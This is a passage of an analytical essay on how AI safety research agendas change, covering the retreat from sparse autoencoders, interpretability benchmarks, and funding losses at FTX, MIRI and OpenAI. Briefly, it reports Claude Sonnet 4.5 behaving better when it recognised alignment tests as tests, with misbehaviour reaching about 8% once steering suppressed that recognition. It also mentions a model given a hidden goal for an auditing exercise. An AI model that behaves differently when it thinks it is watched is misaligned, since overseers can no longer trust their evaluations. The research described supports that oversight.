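The competing tool was a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's activity by a weight learned from labelled examples and adds up the results. On the unfamiliar requests, the probe scored about 0.999 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every harmful request above every harmless one. A detector using a single autoencoder entry could not fit the training examples. A detector using about 20 entries could fit them, but it did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap.

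The autoencoders also seemed to lose relevant information. A linear probe trained on the rebuilt activity scored 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar requests than one trained on the original activity. After the extra chat training, the gap was 0.039.

The autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in its data. Only the harmless examples contained questions, so a detector could have done well by looking for question marks. Fixing this flaw helped the linear probe too, which made the comparison slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

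One reader raised the more basic objection that the researchers had trained the probe to find their own concept of harm, while the autoencoder might have found the model's slightly different one. Smith and colleagues had become less sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should outperform the probe. Their result is good evidence that the autoencoder was worse than the probe at a useful task, but much weaker evidence that it misdescribes what happens inside a model.

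Sparse autoencoders have done better when researchers did not know what they were looking for. In one of Nanda's favourite examples, Anthropic researchers gave a model a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. A team using sparse autoencoders won.

### Who found the evidence?

Nanda's team did not think its own result was enough to justify changing direction, and also cited three other studies.

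Two fellows in Nanda's stream led the broadest of them, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). It used 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as telling whether a headline had appeared on a newspaper's front page, to test whether adding sparse autoencoders would help a researcher who already had five standard methods. With plenty of data, the autoencoders looked like the best choice on 14 of the tasks, but including them slightly lowered average performance on new examples. They gave no consistent advantage when data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled, or when the test examples differed from the training ones.

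The fellows had hoped for the opposite result, writing in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that "we really wanted SAEs to win". Early successes kept disappearing when they looked harder for a good competing method. The autoencoders' win rate rose from 2.2% to 19.6% when they could use information from a whole text instead of only its end, but fell to 8.7% against a competing method that could do the same. The autoencoders also seemed to succeed at finding misleading patterns in datasets, but a check Nanda suggested showed that ordinary probes could find them too.

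In the second study, *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) tried to make two small models forget dangerous biology. Suppressing several entries at once removed several topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing method. Conmy is a former fellow of Nanda's and now works for him.

Only the third study, *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), came from outside Nanda's circle, mostly from researchers at Stanford. *AxBench* compared ways of detecting a concept in a model and of steering the model towards it. Asking for the concept in the prompt was the best way to steer, and sparse autoencoders were not competitive at either task.

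So Nanda's team, or people he had trained, contributed to three of the four results behind the decision. This is some of the best evidence that mentorship can speed up testing. Two fellows ran a large, careful study of a tool they liked, and their mentor made the test harder for the tool to pass. The outsiders also benefited from his team's work, because *AxBench* used the autoencoders and concept lists from Gemma Scope.

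But *AxBench* appeared in January 2025, a month before the fellows' paper and two months before the team's report. Without Nanda's stream, the field would probably still have had a serious negative result at about the same time, though fewer such results overall. The earlier delay had little to do with a shortage of people, since the team had plenty of talent and computing power. It was measuring the wrong thing, and adding six fellows to improve the same metric would not have helped.

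An earlier hint had also come from MATS. In a comment on the team's report, a participant in the 2023 program said their group had found that a very simple method, subtracting the average activity for one class of examples from the average for another, worked well for both detection and steering. The result became one figure in a larger paper. The group never compared the method with sparse autoencoders because those were only just becoming popular.

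The four results are also less independent than they look, because all of them used Gemma models. Kantamneni and colleagues did repeat their main tests on a Llama model from Meta, with autoencoders made by a different group.

Later evidence is mixed. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) found that Wu and colleagues had judged sparse autoencoders too harshly. When they used labelled data to choose and name the entries, sparse autoencoders steered almost as well as a common method of light retraining, though not as well as prompting. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) is less encouraging. It compares trained autoencoders with versions in which one part stays fixed at random values. When detectors could use five entries, the partly random versions were only 3–8% worse.

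### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

In a March 2025 post, Smith and colleagues announced that they were giving sparse autoencoder research lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They still expected sparse autoencoders to be useful for some tasks. Nanda later told 80,000 Hours that he had written the post "slightly provocatively" to help the field move on, and that people had often misread it as saying sparse autoencoders didn't work.

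The team made a bigger change in December, when *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gave up the aim of completely reverse-engineering networks and called on others to join the team. It advised researchers to pick a problem that matters for the safety of powerful AI, find a task on today's models that measures progress on that problem, and try the simplest methods first. They could still follow their curiosity, but after a fixed time, ideally about two weeks, they should look for a task that shows whether they have found anything real.

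Their main example was Anthropic's testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model had appeared to misbehave in 0% of alignment tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers suppressed that recognition with a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts, the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. Alex Turner's stream had helped pioneer this kind of tool. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the steering vector, despite all the work that had gone into them.

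MATS's description of the stream changed too. What seems to be the older version of MATS's *Neel Nanda* lists only interpretability, while the current one adds AI control and monitoring. According to the page, Nanda began to grow pessimistic about the ambitious aim in mid-2024, about a year and a half before the call for others to follow. Some trainees will have chosen projects in that time without knowing how far his confidence had fallen.

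Nanda could make this change while keeping his field, his team and his job. He told 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance of "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a medium one. The team also said Google gave it a lot of freedom to choose its work. A researcher who has raised money for an organisation devoted to one method would have much more to lose from such a change.

### Did the field follow?

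Some researchers moved in the same direction, but it is hard to say how many did so because of Nanda. By the time of the interview, he thought the field had already corrected itself to a fair degree. One commenter on the December post had announced a similar move almost a year earlier. The team also credited other researchers with helping it reach its conclusions.

Few of the summer 2025 posters at MATS covered sparse autoencoders, but this is weak evidence that the field changed course, because so much of the interpretability work there came from Nanda's own fellows. It shows a mentor redirecting his own stream, which is a much smaller achievement.

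Many people kept working on sparse autoencoders. For example, the November 2026 paper *Understanding Sparse Autoencoder Dictionary Size for Unlearning and Mechanistic Interpretability in LLMs* had support from the European Research Council and an Austrian institute's program on responsible AI. Its researchers did not need the approval of Nanda or of an AI safety funder.

Others defended the ambitious aim. Three days after Nanda's talk, Leo Gao of OpenAI, speaking for himself, replied in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. He argued that knowing why a safety method works gives a better chance of seeing when it will fail, especially on future systems unlike today's. He compared full understanding to a debugger, which lets a programmer see what a program is doing instead of guessing from its output.

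Gao also disputed the claim that ambitious work has no good measures of progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen attention heads, components that move information between words. Each head had 64 channels, for a total of over 1,500. Using a newer method, Gao's team at OpenAI explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. Gao acknowledged that the comparison is not quite fair, because his team had trained new models to be easy to understand, while the earlier researchers had studied an existing one.

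Anthropic has backed both approaches. Gao counts its circuit tracing, which follows the steps a model takes to reach an answer, as ambitious work that gives up some rigour to be usable on large models. The December post presents the steering of Claude Sonnet 4.5 as exemplary pragmatic work. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had also argued publicly for the field in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. In *on optimism for interpretability*, Goodfire commits to building advanced AI systems that people can understand.

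Not everyone who found sparse autoencoders disappointing drew Nanda's conclusion, since someone can reject the tool and still think that full understanding is the right aim. Christopher Potts, who co-wrote *AxBench*, argues in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things, and that AI researchers should be as ambitious as biologists.

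Other critics objected to the new way of choosing research. Richard Ngo, who had criticised Open Philanthropy's part in the field's direction, replied to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that people usually can't say in advance how a major breakthrough will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have justified their work by its effects within ten years. *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that if researchers judge interpretability by how well it beats simpler methods, the work that scores best will survive, whether or not it explains anything. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* asks what larger plan the pragmatic work serves, when ambitious work might at least one day guarantee that a model is honest.

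The team accepted that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries and wanted some people to keep doing it. But it thought the next researcher to join would probably do more good with a pragmatic project. That argument is sensible, but if most newcomers follow the advice, the ambitious work could end up with too few people, and the advice would then be wrong. For this reason, one reader of Gao's post was pleased that OpenAI and Google DeepMind were taking different approaches.

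Dan Hendrycks, a longtime critic of mechanistic interpretability, thanked Nanda for explaining himself in public, since "Most people pivot quietly". But he thought the disappointment had been foreseeable and blamed a culture of "genius worship" around Chris Olah, whose early work had drawn Nanda into the field. If Hendrycks is right, many researchers entered the field because they admired Olah, and some may now be changing direction because of Nanda. Even if both decisions are correct, these researchers could be relying too much on other people's judgement. Nanda says he is now much less confident that he can predict which sophisticated techniques will matter.

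### How common is this?

The case shows that a champion can give up a favoured method after helping to produce the evidence against it, and that one person's change of mind can redirect many others through a research team, a list of suggested problems and two groups of fellows a year. It offers less evidence on whether trainees change course. Kantamneni and Engels published results they had not wanted, but later fellows joined after the stream had changed direction, so they did not have to give up a method.

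Nanda's case also can't show how often champions change course after disappointing results. It is well known partly because he announced his change of mind and argued for it. Suppose 20 champions get disappointing results, and four publicly change course while 16 carry on. If people hear about all four who changed but only two of the 16 who didn't, two-thirds of the cases they know about will be reversals, even though only one in five champions changed course.

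A fairer study would choose its agendas before anyone knew how they would turn out. Researchers could pick agendas at random from the first annual *Shallow review* of technical AI safety, published in 2023, and follow every one, including those that have since disappeared. They would record what each champion had predicted, what the experiments found, and what the champion and the trainees were working on two years later. Some people would have been right to carry on, so the researchers should also check whether those who did gave a good reason or ignored the result.

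Estimating how often champions change course after disappointing results would require a fairly large sample of agendas. If ten of the agendas had disappointing results and five of their champions changed course, the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 81%. If 20 out of 40 champions changed course, the range would be 34% to 66%.

People outside each agenda would also have to decide which results count as disappointing, preferably by comparing them with the champion's earlier predictions and without knowing what the champion did next. Otherwise the study would miss the most stubborn champions, who may never admit that a result was disappointing.

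## What happens when a leader or funder withdraws?

How much an agenda depends on one person or funder is clearest after they withdraw. AI safety has had only a few such withdrawals, most of them recent. Medicine offers better evidence because economists have measured what happens to a research area when its leading scientist dies.

### When an eminent scientist dies early

In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (2019), Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin identified 452 scientists, from a pool of 12,935 elite American life scientists, who died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. Their median age at death was 61. Such deaths make a good natural experiment because they are seldom related to how promising the research is.

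The economists defined each scientist's research areas narrowly. They took the papers the scientist had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, then used a search tool to find other papers on the same subject. The tool compares wording and subject headings, not authors or citations, so the results don't favour the scientist's friends. For a 1998 paper on yeast by the biologist Ira Herskowitz, it found 72 related articles. The economists counted each such group as one subfield, for a total of 3,076.

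To estimate what would have happened if the scientists had lived, the economists matched each of these papers with others from the same journal and year. The matching papers had similar numbers of authors and citations, and their senior authors were eminent scientists of about the same age who were still alive. This produced 31,142 comparison subfields.

The comparison is necessary because activity in a subfield tends to decline over time anyway. Suppose people who never worked with the leading scientist publish 100 papers a year in both kinds of subfield. A few years later, they publish 81 a year where the leader lived and 88 a year where the leader died. Their output has fallen in both, but it is 8.6% higher where the leader died, and that difference is the effect of the death.

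The 8.6% increase is the study's estimate for people who had never written a paper with the scientist. The output of former co-authors fell by 20.7%. Since co-authors had written only about a tenth of the papers, the subfield's total output hardly changed. The outsiders' gains grew over time and had made up for the co-authors' losses after five years.

The outsiders' extra papers were also unusually influential. The number in the top 1% by citations rose by about 38%, and the number in the next 4% rose by 26%, while the number of little-cited papers didn't rise. Most of the growth came from people who had done little or no earlier work in the subfield, not from the dead scientist's established rivals. These newcomers worked on the subfield's main questions but drew on newer research from elsewhere.

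However, the newcomers did not publish more in total. They moved to these subfields from others, so part of the growth came at the expense of the areas they left. The gains were also largest in subfields that had been losing momentum before the leader died. Azoulay and colleagues decline to draw policy conclusions, and they think most of these leaders did more good than harm over their careers.

### How insiders keep outsiders away

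Few of the eminent scientists were in a position to keep rivals out by controlling grants or journals. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on an NIH funding panel, and another three edited journals. The scientist's standing mattered more. Outsiders' output rose by about 18% after the death of a scientist who had received more NIH money than the median, compared with 1% after the death of one who had received less. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge an eminent scientist.

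The colleagues left behind may have had more control over money. Outsiders gained less ground where the dead scientist's co-authors had sat on funding panels or held a large share of the subfield's grants, and where researchers mostly worked with one another. These are only correlations, and some of the differences could be due to chance.

*Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang, 2008), an earlier study of 112 scientists who died suddenly, helps to explain the co-authors' decline. It found that after a scientist's death, co-authors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5–8% and did not recover. The fall was largest among co-authors who worked on the subjects most similar to the scientist's, which suggests that they had lost a source of ideas. It was not largest among co-authors of scientists with links to NIH panels, as we would expect if the scientists had mainly helped them get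 grants.

An alignment champion could deter rivals in the same way without ever reviewing a grant application, but the rest of the pattern may not carry over. After a biologist died, the NIH still had its budget, and many trained biologists could move into the area. A philanthropic funder's money disappears when the funder fails, and a young field has fewer people ready to take over. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results outside the life sciences, and suggest that gatekeeping might even help a new field by letting people build on shared assumptions.

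Champions and funders in alignment also tend to leave by choice. If a champion gives up on an agenda, other people have some reason to doubt it, which they wouldn't have if the champion had died suddenly.

### The collapse of the FTX Future Fund

The most abrupt loss of AI safety funding came in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. His FTX Future Fund had given at least $18.7 million, and perhaps $32 million, to AI safety between February and August of that year. The grants stopped, and some recipients faced demands to return money they had received.

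Redwood Research lost one of its two main backers when the FTX fund failed. In 2022 it received $6.6 million from the FTX fund and $10.7 million from Open Philanthropy. In 2023 it received $5.3 million from Open Philanthropy, so its recorded grants from the two funders fell by 69%. Its spending probably fell by less, because a grant can cover several years. Redwood still set out its agenda on AI control in 2023, and that agenda became one of the most popular in the field. Already having a second backer must have helped.

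The field also kept growing, with a record number of new organisations in 2024. The FTX fund had made grants for only about six months, hardly long enough for an agenda to come to depend on it. Individual researchers may have fared much worse. Someone who gave up a job for a one-year grant could have left the field without affecting any of these totals.

### MIRI and agent foundations

MIRI had been the home of agent foundations for over a decade when it parted with the team in 2024. It had changed direction several times before. MIRI began in 2000 by trying to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and turned to alignment around 2003. Its focus became agent foundations in 2013 and a more engineering-heavy program in 2017. By the end of 2020, Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, had concluded that the newer program had "largely failed".

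MIRI (2024) said it had changed direction again, this time towards policy and public communication, because its leaders had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time and because the public and politicians had taken warnings about AI more seriously than those leaders expected. One colleague disagreed in the same announcement, arguing that research was still what MIRI did best in the longer run and that its agent foundations work could help regulators. MIRI did start a new research team, but to work on the technical side of governance. Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, expected the team to have five to eight people by the end of the year.

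MIRI's leaders considered giving the agent foundations team a different focus, or letting it raise its own money under MIRI's legal umbrella, but decided against both. In the discussion under *MIRI updates*, a MIRI staff member explained that the leadership "didn't have enough aggregate hope" in the work to keep supporting it. The staff member personally thought the work did more good than harm.

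MIRI was expanding when it let its theorists go, and lack of money was not the reason. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) projected that it would spend $5.6 million that year and $6.5 million to $7 million in 2025, and said it had not needed to raise funds for some time. It reported $16 million in reserves, which would last just over two years.

The researchers had much less security. Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (August 2024) that he had been out of work for over a month and had no grant yet. Discussions about the team's future had taken up much of his research time in the first half of the year, and applying for grants and jobs then took up more. He asked readers for monthly donations. He planned to continue his research on when an AI system that can modify itself will keep the properties that make it safe. He also planned to work more openly, because MIRI's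 secrecy had left him feeling burned out and, he thought, had slowed the work.

The team did not stay together. One person who helped its members look for a new sponsor at first thought MIRI was making a bad mistake, but later decided that the researchers might do better in their own organisation than in one with little hope for their work. Another reader thought they might also find it easier to raise money from people who disliked MIRI's politics. But AFFINE, a network set up for agent foundations researchers, got only small sums from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. A later commenter reported that the team still had no new home and that its members would probably have to apply for money separately.

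A related line of mathematical work did better. The Israeli nonprofit ALTER (2024) reported that its American sister project had hired Alex Appel and another researcher while MIRI was moving away from such work. The project supports the learning-theoretic agenda of Vanessa Kosoy, who uses mathematics to study how an agent learns and what would make it safe. Her team has funding from Open Philanthropy and two British government bodies until about the end of 2027, according to ALTER (2026).

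Agent foundations has continued on a small scale. *Announcing* (Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2025) invited applications for its third conference, a five-day meeting for about 35 people in March 2026. By that summer, Demski was a MATS mentor with at least 60 applicants. Within two years the agenda had meetings and prospective newcomers again, but it had not replaced the institute that used to pay several of its researchers to work together. The dataset of 323 events lists nothing for agent foundations after MIRI's change of direction, so anyone relying on such a list would wrongly conclude that the agenda had ended.

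### OpenAI's Superalignment team

OpenAI set up its Superalignment team in July 2023 to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people, and promised it 20% of the company's computing power over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded it. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". By August, Fortune (2024) had named eight more safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including the company's co-founder John Schulman.

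Much of the expertise moved quickly. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor, before the end of May to continue the same kind of work, and Schulman followed in August. Some alignment research continued at OpenAI, where Leo Gao's team was still working on interpretability in 2025. But the departing researchers could not take the promised computing power with them, and nobody outside a large AI company could have replaced it.

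Work on scalable oversight, the team's main subject, did not shrink. At MATS, the share of fellows in oversight and control rose from 17% in the winter before the team ended to 31% in the winter after, though some of that increase reflects the growing popularity of control. AI companies need ways to supervise their own models, so a researcher who leaves one company can take this agenda to another. Demski had no such market for his skills. That difference probably explains more about how the two agendas fared than the size of the backer each lost.

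### Open Philanthropy leaves some areas

In June 2024, Good Ventures, Open Philanthropy's main funder, announced that it would stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its annual giving and would not expand into new ones for the time being. Dustin Moskovitz explained that grants took up his attention and energy as well as his money.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, thought the announcement was misleading. He argued that if a funder leaves an area, an organisation that works in two areas should still be able to get money for the other one. He said Open Philanthropy had ruled out people and groups associated with certain ideas, however good the rest of their work was. He blamed a fear of controversy, though he warned that he was speculating about motives. He also had a stake in the matter, as his own organisation was, with MIRI, among those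 he listed as no longer able to get money.

He was too pessimistic about at least Redwood. He guessed, very uncertainly, that it would not get funding if it applied, but Coefficient Giving staff have since recommended more than $70 million for it. Open Philanthropy also supported Kosoy's team, so it did not reject all mathematical work on alignment.

Another participant in the discussion suggested a simpler explanation, that Open Philanthropy might be funding few technical projects of any kind, since it listed only two grantmakers for technical AI safety. Habryka replied that it still spent around $50 million a year on them. A third critic did not much mind Open Philanthropy dropping parts of the community, but complained that it discouraged the people it did fund from speaking bluntly about AI risk.

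Habryka also described how a funder can influence people who never take its money. The Alignment Research Center and METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's grants because of conflicts of interest. They therefore took much of the money available from other funders, which left everyone else more dependent on Open Philanthropy.

### Poor prospects or a lost backer?

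After a leader or funder withdraws, an agenda may shrink because informed people have judged it unpromising or because nobody else could fund it. The number of researchers falls in either case. The field saves money and people's time if the judgement was right, but it may drop a good idea before testing it if the agenda only lost its sole backer.

When an agenda shrinks after a funder withdraws, comparing the researchers who lost funding with those who kept it can help show why. For example, an agenda might have 20 researchers, 12 of whom lose their funding. Two years later, three of the 12 are still working on it. If seven of the eight who kept their funding are too, the lost money probably explains the decline. If only two of the eight are, about a quarter of each group has stayed, and the researchers have probably lost faith in the agenda.

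It would also help to know what the funder thought before it withdrew. A written assessment that named disappointing results would suggest a scientific judgement, particularly if the funder had said in advance what would disappoint it. A funder that ran out of money, or left to protect its reputation, has given no evidence about the research. Other funders' refusals are informative only if they had money to spare and looked at the work themselves, rather than refusing because the main funder had left.

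The FTX collapse could support a study much like those of Azoulay and colleagues, because the collapse had nothing to do with the quality of anyone's research. Researchers could compare projects that received FTX money with similar ones that had other funders, and follow the people and their papers for several years. Projects still waiting for a decision in November 2022 would be especially useful. There may be too few of them to learn much about any single agenda, but they could show how often alignment research survives the loss of a backer.

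By these standards, MIRI's withdrawal was mainly a judgement about the research, since it had the money and chose to spend it elsewhere. But MIRI was comparing agent foundations with policy work and assumed AI would arrive soon, so its decision is weaker evidence about the agenda's prospects if AI takes longer. The difficulties that followed seem to have come more from losing a backer. Demski wanted to continue, and people inside and outside MIRI advised him to, but he spent months looking for a salary.

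Open Philanthropy's withdrawal is the hardest of these cases to interpret. If it withdrew mostly because Moskovitz had limited attention, or because of concerns about reputation, as Habryka thinks, then a grantee's loss of funding is weak evidence of the quality of its work. Other funders would be wrong to treat it as a warning.

### Do the new funders judge independently?

Researchers whose agenda lost its backer in 2026 would have more funders to apply to than in 2025. The 2026 digest includes the OpenAI Foundation, Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that has started to make grants, none of which gave to AI safety in 2025. The digest's estimate of their combined giving in 2026 is about $274 million, most of it from the OpenAI Foundation.

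The OpenAI Foundation does not need Coefficient Giving's money, but it owns a large stake in OpenAI, and OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba runs the foundation's AI safety team. The team's interests include biosecurity, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and AI's effects on young people. A researcher in agent foundations who lost a grant elsewhere might find little to apply for there.

Habryka, one of Open Philanthropy's sharpest critics, announced Lightcone Commons in 2026 and now has a say in how the fund of about $20 million chooses its grants. Like the Survival and Flourishing Fund, it has several evaluators rate applications separately. They could give a second opinion on a project that Coefficient Giving had turned down. But part of the fund's starting money comes from Moskovitz, who is also Coefficient Giving's main donor, so both would lose funding if he stopped giving. BlueDot,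 which gets money from Coefficient Giving, is exposed to the same risk.

New funders may also have to rely on other people's judgement because they have so few staff. According to the digest, the OpenAI Foundation has two people working on AI safety, or one for every $125 million it is expected to give. Coefficient Giving has 70, or one for every $14 million. A team of two can make a few very large grants or rely on outside advisors, but there are few experienced advisors, and other donors consult them too.

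Lists of grants can't show how independent these funders are. Two funders may back the same organisation because they share an advisor, or because both can see that it is good. Rejections would be better evidence. Coefficient Giving could ask the applicants it turns down whether they found money elsewhere within a year, and from whom. If hardly any did, the other funders either share its judgement or follow its lead. To find out which, the funders could rate the same applications before discussing them and check how often they disagreed.
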